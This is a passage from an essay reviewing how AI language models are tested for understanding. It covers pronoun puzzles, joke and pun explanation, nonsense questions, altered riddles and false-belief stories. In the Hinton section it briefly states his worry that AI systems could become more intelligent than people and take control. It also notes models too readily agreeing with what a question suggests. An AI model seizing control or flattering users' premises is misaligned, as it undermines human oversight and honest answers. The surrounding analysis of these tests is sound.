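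*A Human-Machine Collaboration Framework for the Development of Schemas* (2024) says that nobody can claim human-level ability until systems score 100 percent on every type of schema. That standard is higher than average human performance, which was between 92 and 97 percent in the two studies above.

The revision fairly corrects the original claim, but RoBERTa's pass still meant something. In 2012 the designers said that a program that failed would obviously have serious gaps in its understanding. If failing is evidence of such gaps, passing must be at least some evidence against them. That evidence may be weak, and the hidden clues and 40,000 practice puzzles made it weaker in RoBERTa's case, because they raised the chance of passing without common sense. RoBERTa had probably learned some of the knowledge that the puzzles call for, in a form that worked for pronouns. The designers' mistake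 was to rely, explicitly, on Dennett's quick-probe assumption and expect that a system with this knowledge "would know even more".

Their evidence that common sense remained unsolved in 2022 is also rather indirect. They cite nonsensical answers from large language models, absurd speech transcriptions and the limits of robots. These failures were real, but most came from systems other than those that had done well on pronouns. The paper adds that AI tends to have more trouble with concrete things, such as a pot falling off a counter, than with abstractions, which also fits the car wash question of 2026.

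### Harder pronoun tests

WinoGrande, the collection that supplied RoBERTa's practice puzzles, was meant to be a harder test. To remove hidden clues, Sakaguchi and colleagues used RoBERTa to turn each puzzle into a list of numbers, then trained many simple programs to guess the answer from the numbers alone. They threw out puzzles that at least three quarters of these programs got right, and repeated the process until few such puzzles remained. In one rejected puzzle, a monkey loves balls, ignores blocks and finds "them" exciting. A program can solve it by matching "exciting" with the thing the monkey loves.

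On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent and people scored 94 percent. Within about two years, a system called UNICORN reached 91 percent, narrowing the gap to three points. GPT-4 later scored 87.5 percent after seeing only a few examples. Kocijan and colleagues point out that many WinoGrande puzzles are flawed. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", and the reader must choose which. The answer is already given in the sentence, which describes the tablecloths as square.

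In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found 82 unsuitable puzzles among the 1,267 that researchers commonly use for testing. They reworded the others so that the missing noun came at the end, without changing the meaning. All the models they tested did worse on the reworded puzzles. The accuracy of the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 percent, and on a sample of 100 of the original Winograd sentences it fell from 88 to 66 percent.

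Memorization may explain part of the larger drop, because the original sentences have been online for years and one large collection of training text contains 58 percent of them. Memorization is a poor explanation for the drop on WinoGrande, where scores also fell for models whose training text contained none of the puzzles. The new wording also required a new scoring method, so some of the drop may come from the scoring rather than a failure to understand the new sentences. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after the noun, and for the reworded ones they compared the probabilities of the noun itself.

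Pronouns in ordinary writing are another test, and should be easier than the schemas if those are as hard as their designers thought. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) compared Llama 3.1, a general language model, with Maverick, a program built to work out which words refer to the same thing. Llama did better on the Winograd sentences, by 82 percent to 71. Maverick did better on a collection of real texts that included web forums and video blogs, by 90 to 84, and on a collection of English exam texts, by 94 to 88. So a system can be better at the puzzles but worse at the everyday task they were supposed to represent. Llama was still right most of the time on both collections, so the results are more a reason to distrust rankings based on the puzzles than a sign that it couldn't handle pronouns.

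*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. Language models do well on the standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. Researchers still use the format, for example to compare models in Estonian (*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, 2025).

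These scores don't describe the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Even a nearly perfect score on WinoGrande would be hard to interpret, because about 6 percent of the questions usually used for testing are faulty.

Other successors test reasons as well as answers. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others had suggested requiring explanations, but the designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark them. Later collections such as WinoWhy avoided this problem by having a system tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues reported that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice.

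## Explaining why a joke is funny

In April 2022 Google introduced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes in its own words. It had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about three times as many as GPT-3. One of the jokes, reprinted in the magazine Vice, was a riddle about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella. The answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other keeps the rain off. PaLM replied, "This joke is an anti-joke", and explained that the answer is obvious but "you were expecting a funny answer".

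PaLM's explanation was correct, and PaLM had to detect the missing punchline to produce it. But the explanation doesn't mention zebras or umbrellas, so it would fit any other anti-joke equally well.

Google's researchers wrote the test jokes themselves so that PaLM couldn't have seen them before. They acknowledged that the jokes relied on familiar premises, such as wordplay or a reversal of expectations. A model can't repeat a stored explanation of a new joke, but it can still use a stock formula, such as pointing to a word with two meanings. The few published examples also didn't show how often PaLM got a joke wrong.

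### Hinton's criterion

Geoffrey Hinton, known for his work on neural networks, tried PaLM while he worked at Google. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (May 2023), he said he had been using the explanation of jokes as "a kind of litmus test" of whether AI systems understood what was going on, and was "slightly shocked" that PaLM could do it. In a later podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said this had always been "a criterion" for him because "you have to understand quite a lot" to see why a joke is funny. He named PaLM's ability to explain jokes as one of two things that had made him realize how dangerous AI was.

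His argument goes roughly like this:

- PaLM could explain why jokes were funny.
- Nothing can do that without understanding quite a lot.
- So PaLM understood quite a lot.
- Systems that understand this much, and learn better than brains do, could become more intelligent than people and take control.

Hinton didn't tell PBS how many jokes he had tried or how often PaLM had failed, so "could explain" might mean nearly always or only now and then. If PaLM explained one joke in five, its successes might still be impressive, but it would be hard to say that it understood jokes in general.

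The claim that nothing could explain a joke without understanding a lot is Dennett's quick-probe assumption again. It is reasonable for people, but it holds for a machine only if there is no easier way to produce a good explanation. There are at least two easier ways besides memorization. A machine could use a stock formula, or it could rely on the questioner to identify the text as a joke. PaLM could do the latter because Google's prompt was "Explain this joke".

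Whether PaLM understood depends on what "understand" means. Hinton wasn't claiming that it was conscious, and told PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". In his example, a chatbot keeps telling him about Beyoncé, and he realizes that it thinks he is a teenage girl. He meant "thinks" in its ordinary sense, and the chatbot's mistaken picture of him would explain what it wrote. This use of the word is close to the internal-model sense of understanding, which comes in degrees, so a system's model of the world can be good enough to explain one joke but not another.

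Even if explaining a joke shows that a model understands it, that is little evidence that the model is dangerous. Hinton gave PBS two further reasons for changing his mind, neither of which depends on PaLM's ability to explain jokes. He said that ChatGPT had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person, though it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He also said that copies of a model on different computers can share what they learn by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second, while people share a few hundred bits a second by talking.

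Press coverage sometimes gave the joke a larger role in Hinton's thinking. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports a conversation between Hinton and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The headline links his realization that "we were history" to the joke, but in the article that remark comes straight after his point about how fast neural networks share information.

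Gary Marcus shares Hinton's worry but, unlike Hinton, denies that the models really understand what they say. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus writes that even if Hinton is wrong about some of the science, he is "right about what's at stake".

### Cartoons from The New Yorker

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), Hessel, Marasović and colleagues tested a version of Hinton's criterion on a larger scale, and in 2023 they added results for GPT-4. They used 704 cartoons from The New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions and the editors choose three finalists. In one cartoon the mugs are enormous, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice the size of the mugs and think how much milk they would need.

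In the easiest task, a system had to choose a cartoon's real caption from five options. The other four were finalists from other weeks' contests, so they were good jokes written for different cartoons.

| System | What it received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 20% |
| T5, trained on the task | the captions alone | 19.4% |
| CLIP, trained on the task | the cartoon | 62.3% |
| GPT-3, trained on the task | a written description | 75.1% |
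| GPT-4, shown five examples | a written description | 84.5% |
| People | the cartoon | 94.0% |

T5's score means the captions didn't give the answer away the way parts of the Winograd sentences had. The gap of about 30 points between CLIP and people is harder to interpret, since some of CLIP's errors probably came from misreading the drawing. GPT-4, which worked from descriptions of the drawings, came within 10 points of people. But the descriptions noted what was unusual about the scene, and noticing that is often a large part of getting the joke. The human score is also rough, because it came from three people, two of whom were among the researchers.

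Paid judges compared pairs of explanations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which. They preferred the person's in 68 percent of pairs. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole are looking at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 misidentified the hole as the modern architecture. Its explanation evidently described the right kind of joke but applied it to the wrong object.

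GPT-4 did better than its two-to-one loss suggests, because one of the researchers wrote most of the human explanations and left out any joke they didn't understand. Hessel and colleagues had first tried paid online workers, but their explanations weren't satisfactory. Ordinary people might also have lost to a careful expert who explained only jokes the expert was sure of. The judges were unanimous on only 47 of the 130 pairs, preferring the person's explanation in 39 and GPT-4's in 8.

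The models improved quickly. Judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's 93 percent of the time when both models were given the same number of examples. So by 2023 the best models could often explain a joke, though less reliably than a person who was good at it. This supports a modest version of Hinton's first premise.

### Six hundred jokes

The cartoons are one narrow kind of humor, and most other research had used simple puns. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) compared four kinds of joke, with 150 of each. Two kinds were puns, one playing on two meanings of a word and the other on two words that sound alike, as when someone who has swallowed food coloring has "dyed a little inside". The other two kinds were popular jokes from Reddit, one requiring only common sense and the other requiring knowledge of particular people or events.

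The researchers had eight models explain every joke. The models were the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. One of the researchers, a linguist, then scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

GPT-4o did best on all four kinds of joke, but no model was reliable on all of them. Puns on a single word were the easiest. Puns on similar sounds were harder, probably because a language model receives tokens and has to learn pronunciation from text. The Reddit jokes were harder still. Overall, explanations were more often incomplete than wrong. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and the smaller reasoning model was the worst of the eight models tested. Loakman and colleagues suggest that its training had concentrated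 on math and code, and that it may have abandoned reasonable first answers as it continued reasoning.

One of the jokes was that Tide, a brand of laundry detergent, had made so much money from teenage snackers that it could afford to advertise at the Super Bowl. The joke refers to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat detergent capsules. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all identified the reference. The smaller version of GPT-4o explained the joke as meaning that teenagers are messy eaters and so buy more detergent.

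A person who had missed the craze might well have given the same explanation. Models fail on jokes like this one partly because they lack general knowledge, and a larger model has room to store more of it. The study also has no human baseline, because nobody asked ordinary people to explain the jokes without preparation. The scoring was uncertain too. Two students rescored 320 of the explanations and agreed with the linguist about which were good only 80.5 percent of the time. So the study shows that a model's success with one kind of joke poorly predicts its success with another, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

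### Jokes that aren't

All of these tests gave the models real jokes, so a system would not score any lower for assuming that every text was funny and looking for a double meaning until it found one.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, asked seven models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral 3 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1) whether a sentence contained a pun. Their average accuracy on existing collections was above 83 percent, partly because of giveaway phrases. In a standard collection, for example, nearly every sentence of the form "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" was a pun, so a model could learn to recognize the form without getting the joke.

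To find out how much the models relied on such phrases, the researchers put together 1,200 sentences that used six of them. Half the sentences were puns, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." Replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" removes the pun. The models' accuracy fell by 15 percent on these sentences.

It fell by 50 percent on another set, for which the researchers had taken 200 puns and ruined each one in four ways. One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on" and dragons belong in fairy tales. The altered versions replaced "dragon" with:

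- "wyvern", another mythical beast, which keeps the fairy tale but loses the sound
- "prolong", which keeps the other meaning but loses the beast
- "brag gone", which keeps something of the sound and means nothing
- "tick", a random word

The models tended to call all of these puns. GPT-4o was the best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33 percent of the versions like "brag gone" and 59 percent of those like "prolong". Random guessing would have rejected half. All seven models were right about 80 percent of the time or more on randomly generated sentences with no pun in them, so they mainly made mistakes on sentences that looked like puns.

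Asking a model to tell a pun from a version with the key word replaced is a stricter test of Hinton's claim than asking it to explain the joke. Anyone who understands why "dragon" is funny should also know that "wyvern" isn't, because the pun depends on the word's sound. A system that labels everything a pun would get every real pun right, so requiring it to reject the ruined ones too makes an undeserved pass much less likely. Researchers have altered well-known riddles for the same reason. Elazar and colleagues applied a similar rule to Winograd schemas, where a model scored only if it got both sentences in a pair right.

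The result also counts against the strongest form of the premise that explaining jokes requires a lot of understanding. GPT-4o was the best of the eight models at explaining real jokes, but it still found puns in sentences that had none. Native English speakers examined 80 of its wrong answers. In 66 of them, GPT-4o had claimed a double meaning that the sentence didn't support. It had given a word a meaning it doesn't have in only 9, so most of its mistakes were about how puns work rather than what words mean.

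GPT-4o may still have been doing more than matching patterns. Zangari and Marcuzzo also trained RoBERTa, the older model that had beaten the Winograd challenge, to detect puns. On the standard collection it scored 92.5 on a scale that penalizes both missed puns and false alarms, about the same as GPT-4o's 93. They then gathered 128 puns that they had found online, remembered or made up, and rewrote each one as a sentence without a pun. RoBERTa's score dropped to 64, slightly below the 67 that a program would get by calling everything a pun, while GPT-4o's dropped only to 87. RoBERTa had apparently learned the quirks of the standard collection, but GPT-4o's smaller drop suggests that it had learned a good deal more.

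Some of the errors on ruined puns may also be excusable. A person who knew the original might hear "drag on" in "brag gone" and call it a bad pun, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their altered sentences may be puns by accident. They also suspect that the models too readily agreed with what the question seemed to suggest, which would be a fault of performance rather than competence. That can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt for most models defined a pun and gave three examples of sentences without one. Without a human baseline, it is hard to say how many of the ruined puns a careful reader would reject.

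The models in both 2025 studies are now several generations old, and the 2026 papers add little new evidence about whether models can explain jokes. *Harm or Humor* (2026) states that language models often struggle to truly understand jokes and that small changes in wording can disrupt their apparent understanding, but it relies on studies from 2023 to 2025, including the two above. *Jokes Aside* (2026) argues that large models can understand and produce humor. It bases this on a model that wrote jokes on request and explained one of them, a pun about computers that need the right "syntax" to laugh. Hinton relied on the same kind of evidence in 2022, and it has the same weakness here.

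*Jokes Aside* objects that the workings of these models don't help people understand how humor works. That is a fair complaint from a humor researcher, but it has little to do with whether the models get jokes, since many comedians couldn't give a theory of humor either.

### Being funny

Hinton distinguished between explaining jokes and telling them. According to Information Age, he said in his conversation with Li that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, "but we'll get there". Many people can also explain jokes but not write good ones. In one part of the collection, the New Yorker contest drew an average of about 6,100 different captions a week, and only three became finalists. Most of the other entrants could presumably have explained the winning joke.

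Agreeing with people about what is funny is a different ability from explaining a joke. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, tested it with Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available, usually a crude one. They gave 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with ten cards to choose from, to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time, for a total of 9,894 rounds per model.

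The models chose the same card as the human player 13 to 18 percent of the time. Random guessing would match the player 10 percent of the time, and choosing the most popular card without reading the sentence it had to complete would match 19 percent of the time. Claude came closest to the players, and GPT and DeepSeek did worst.

Fettach and colleagues conclude that the task remains largely unsolved. But each round records only one player's choice, so it is unknown how often a second player would have agreed. If two people chose the same card only 20 percent of the time, the best model would match a player's choice nearly as often as another person would. The New Yorker study gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. People guessing which of two captions had been an editors' finalist were right 64.6 percent of the time, and a model that had never seen the cartoons was right 64.5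 percent of the time.

Any two of the models chose the same card in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Part of the reason had nothing to do with humor. DeepSeek favored the third card on the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models also chose jokes about bodies much more often than people did. A simple formula that used a card's position and topic, but not the sentence, could predict more than a third of the choices that Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini made. When a model picks a card because it is third on the list, its choice is not evidence of what it finds funny or whether it understood the joke. The formula predicted only 17 percent of GPT's choices, so they must have depended more on something else.

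This matters for studies that use models as judges, as Ajayi and Mitra (2026) do in *HumorRank*. They had nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, write jokes in response to the same headlines and other prompts. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, compared the jokes in pairs. The judges produced almost the same ranking, disagreeing about which model was funnier in only 2 of the 36 pairs of models. Their agreement doesn't by itself show that the ranking matches people's taste, because two language models may share a taste that people don't. Ajayi and Mitra found that models often judge humor badly, for instance by favoring jokes from their own family of models. They excluded the judges with such faults and compared the rest with people. On pairs where both jokes were funny, the remaining judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

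The tournament ranks models only against other models, so it can't show whether any of them is as funny as a person. It does suggest that writing jokes is partly a separate skill. HumorGen-7B, one of the nine, is a small model that the researchers trained specifically on humor, and it did as well as some far larger ones. If special training can make a small model that funny, a good joke is weaker evidence of broad understanding than Hinton took a good explanation to be.

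## Nonsense questions and altered riddles

People can ruin a pun to test whether a system treats anything shaped like a pun as a pun. They have similarly altered trivia questions, famous riddles and psychologists' stories about mistaken beliefs so that the usual kind of answer no longer fits.

### Questions that make no sense

In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, an early critic of the Winograd challenge, and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions. One was when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Another was what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit.

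*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in The Economist, called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that it babbled when the text contained nothing relevant. He thought most users missed this because they asked questions already answered in publicly available text.

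This conclusion assumes a system that knew what bridges and countries are would have objected to the question. But GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and in most text an answer follows a question. In the discussion of the online reply *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one reader compared GPT-3 to a student bluffing through an exam, who assumes the teacher must want some answer. Another pointed out that if all the questions came from one session, each silly answer became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing, which made further silly answers more likely.

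The reply used a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 correctly gave 1876 as the year the telephone was invented, and said "Yo be real" when a reader asked how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation. So it could flag at least some nonsense when the prompt told it to.

GPT-3 also flagged sensible questions as nonsense, such as who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. The reader who tried this suspected that it was treating any question it couldn't answer as nonsense. Someone else repeated the questions, but had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each and keep the most probable. This time it said there was no record of the size of a certain writer's childhood home, a question it had dismissed as nonsense before. But it now said "Yo be real" when asked if ten elephants could fit in a Tesla, after previously answering "No".

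Ernest Davis, who had written most of the original Winograd schemas, got similarly mixed results. The model identified a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster as nonsense, but it answered that it didn't know whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, or whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. People can answer the tomato question without having read about such a thing, so it is better evidence of a gap in the model's understanding than the questions about obscure ancestors.

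One reader of the reply also argued that the prompt made the test much easier. The reader guessed that a question has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense if the prompt doesn't mention nonsense, but about a 1 in 3 chance if it does. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, a system would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 in the first case, but only by 8 in the second. A system might get the weaker evidence from a simple trick, such as noticing that "Obama" and "prime number" rarely appear in the same sensible sentence.

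This is a good reason to give GPT-3 less credit for passing with the prompt. But it doesn't justify Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no concepts at all, since his questions couldn't distinguish a system that had no idea what a bridge was from one that had some idea but answered as if the questions made sense. One question, which asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, wasn't nonsense. A reader pointed out that an asylum seeker had once walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours. GPT-3's answer of 18 hours and 33 minutes was still wrong.

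The questions soon stopped working anyway. According to another reader, the newly released ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's examples correctly without any special prompt.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

By mid-2023, Hofstadter was criticizing a view he had seemed to express a year earlier. In the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim asked him which of his old ideas still mattered. He said that some people consider everything ChatGPT produces inherently meaningless, and called this "a misleading and misled opinion". He thought words have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and consistently over a long time, and that the new systems' words were doing that a great deal. He said that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness, though he didn't know how much.

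Hofstadter still noticed nonsense. ChatGPT had recently offered him a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false when *n* is 1. But he thought such mistakes were becoming rarer, and he was terrified that AI would soon be far more intelligent than people. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post that brought the interview to wider attention, adds that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

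By his account, a series of achievements changed his mind, rather than any single test. He had expected these achievements, from chess and Go to translation and poetry, to take centuries. He remained critical of how people use the models. A few days after the interview appeared, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quoted his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it. This is consistent with what he told Kim, because a system can have ideas and still be wrong.

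### A river crossing with nothing to solve

An altered riddle has a sensible answer, usually an obvious one, but it resembles a famous riddle with a different answer. In the best-known river-crossing riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, one will eat the other. The trick is to bring the goat back partway through.

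*Some tests of how much AI "understands" what it says*, an online post, describes an altered version of the farmer's riddle. A robot has to take three rounds of ammunition up in an elevator that holds only the robot and one round, and the question is what order to take them in. No round can damage another, so any order works, and the robot needs three trips up and two down. The table compares GPT-4's answer with the standard solution to the original riddle.

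| Trip | Standard solution to the farmer's riddle | GPT-4's answer about the elevator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the goat across | Take the armor-piercing round up |
| 2 | Return alone | Return empty |
| 3 | Take the wolf across | Take the high-explosive round up |
| 4 | Bring the goat back | Bring the armor-piercing round back down |
| 5 | Take the cabbage across | Take the incendiary round up |
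| 6 | Return alone | Return empty |
| 7 | Take the goat across again | Take the armor-piercing round up again |

The two columns match step for step. Bringing the goat back saves it from the wolf, but bringing the armor-piercing round back down achieves nothing. GPT-4 called this a classic river-crossing puzzle. It also miscounted its seven trips as five, which is the right number for the question it had actually received.

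This likely happened because texts about carrying three things one at a time very often continue with the farmer's solution, which made its steps probable here too. Leaving out the rule about what eats what changes the text only slightly, but it completely changes the answer.

The post's writer also altered Bertrand Russell's barber paradox. Russell's barber shaves all the men in a village who don't shave themselves, and only those men, so he can neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaved. In the altered version, the barber "shaves himself" and every other man who doesn't shave himself, and the question is whether the barber shaves himself. GPT-4 identified this as the famous paradox and derived a contradiction. The writer says language models answer correctly when told only that a barber shaves himself, and concludes that the resemblance to Russell's paradox must have caused the mistake.

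A single attempt can make a model look better or worse than it is. On another elevator question, about vegetables, GPT-4 was right about a third of the time. The writer expected later models to improve only because companies would "update the cheat sheet", meaning train them on the riddles earlier models had got wrong. Such training may explain some improvements, but if it explained all of them, newer models would do no better than older ones on unpublished alterations.

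### Collections of altered puzzles

Researchers have turned such questions into benchmarks. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a version of the farmer's riddle in which the boat has three separate, secure compartments, so he can take everything across at once. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) sometimes keeps a riddle's story and changes only the question. In one story, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting a single hair wet. The original question is how the dog did it, and the new question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The new question is easier to mark, but it reveals the possible answers, and a guess will be right half the time.

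Testers can also alter a problem by adding a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, which mentions that five of them were smaller than average, though this doesn't change the total. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

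*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents a set of "unpuzzles", famous puzzles changed slightly so that the solution is trivial. In one original, 100 people take turns walking past 100 lockers, opening and closing them in a pattern whose result takes some mathematics to work out. In the unpuzzle, every second locker ends up closed. The puzzle writers had to check that large models still gave the old solution, and try another change if they didn't. Because of this selection, the collection can show that such failures exist, but it will exaggerate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

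In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by collecting 30 riddles from the internet and removing the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday is just a day of the week. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

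| | Original riddles | Riddles with the trick removed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models had almost the same overall scores but had difficulty with opposite questions. In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

The researchers also gave the models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Like GPT-4's elevator answer, this suggests that a remembered solution can lead a model to the wrong answer, but the evidence is more direct.

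A defender of the models could say that looking for a trick is reasonable, since nearly everything that sounds like a riddle has one and "How is this possible?" implies that there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues say the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. This is a little too strong, because the models gave inventive answers to 82.7 percent of the original riddles but only 49.7 percent of the altered ones, so the change in wording did affect them. The rate for people fell much further, from 63.3 percent to 11.6 percent.

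The human baseline is also limited. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. People who knew the one about the horse called Friday might, like the models, have given the horse's name too quickly.

### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children can keep track of what someone else thinks, an ability they call theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Children learn to do this between about four and six, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

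The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models variations on the classic theory-of-mind tests and concluded that the best performed about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's examples, and the models failed.

The changes removed the character's mistaken belief but left most of the story intact. Suppose someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she will see the popcorn and know the label is wrong. A system that has only learned that such stories end in a mistake will still answer "chocolate".

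Kosinski and Ullman mainly disagreed about what the original result showed. Passing a false-belief test is good evidence that a child understands beliefs, because young children are unlikely to have read about such tests. A language model may have been trained on much of the psychology literature, so a pass is weaker evidence. As with the puns, passing both the original and altered versions of a story would be much better evidence. Failing the altered version undermines the comparison with nine-year-olds, which implied that the models had the general ability that children have at that age. It doesn't prove that the model had no grasp of beliefs, just as the barber question didn't prove that GPT-4 couldn't read "shaves himself".

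*Understanding Large Language Models* reports that researchers who combined many earlier tests in 2024 found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on irony and other non-literal language, but it warns that GPT-4's training data probably included the older tests. Another study used a harder version of the Sally and Anne story, which asks what one character thinks another believes. Large models like GPT-4 passed the original, but didn't always pass when the researchers reworded or changed it. So comparing GPT-4 with people on the standard tests shows that it had caught up with them on those tests, but not that its ability would transfer to new ones as a person's does.

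### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

People also miss altered facts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the similar example of asking which comic strip features a black and white cat called Snoopy. Snoopy is a dog, but many people don't notice the mistake. They notice it more often if the question calls him a mouse, which is less like a dog. A common explanation is that people accept a partial match between the question and what they remember.

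Models have made the same kind of mistake. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested them with questions such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid", when the church is in Barcelona. One version of GPT-3 missed such errors 72 percent of the time. A model that answers without correcting a false claim may spread it, which is why *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) treats the problem as a practical risk.

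We don't conclude from the Moses illusion that people misunderstand the story of the ark, because they say Noah when asked directly who built it. Their mistake is one of performance, not competence. It would be unfair to judge a model more harshly for the same mistake without also asking it the direct question. According to the tester, GPT-4 answered correctly when asked directly about barbers.

But people's mistakes and a model's are only partly alike. People confuse Moses with Noah because the two have a lot in common, and the illusion weakens as the wrong word becomes less similar to the right one. GPT-3 accepted that a bridge had crossed Egypt twice, which hardly anyone would, so it also made mistakes where a partial match in memory would not fool a person. The mistakes on altered riddles are closer to the human kind, since they too depend on a strong memory of something similar. But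 models have sometimes carried on with the wrong solution for several paragraphs, while a person would probably question the step that brings the armor-piercing round back down.

In the human experiments, researchers tell people in advance that some questions contain an error and what to say if they find one, yet people still miss some of the errors. By that standard, the "yo be real" prompt gave GPT-3 no unfair help, and Hofstadter's version, which gave no warning, was stricter.

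### Reasoning models

A reasoning model should have a better chance with an altered riddle, because it can list the rules before it answers and notice that nothing in the elevator eats anything else. The scores above are less clear evidence on this than they may seem, because Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the recent models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used extended reasoning. They had turned it off for Qwen 3.5 because the model kept running out of time before it finished answering. Their average of 50.7 percent therefore measures how models perform when they answer more or less immediately, and it probably understates what the same models could do with time to think.

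Even without extended reasoning, the models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent of all the questions right, far more than the people did, and gave a straightforward answer to most of the altered riddles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model from the same company, had one of the largest drops from the original riddles to the altered ones. Seeing tricks everywhere is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and that there are no easy fixes.

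*The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known 2025 study, tested reasoning models on river crossings. Pairs of people had to cross in a boat that held three, under rules about who could be left with whom, and the models failed every version with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that these versions have no solution, because a three-person boat can get at most five pairs across under those rules. The original test had accidentally included nonsense questions, and the right answer to them was that the crossing was impossible.

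## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

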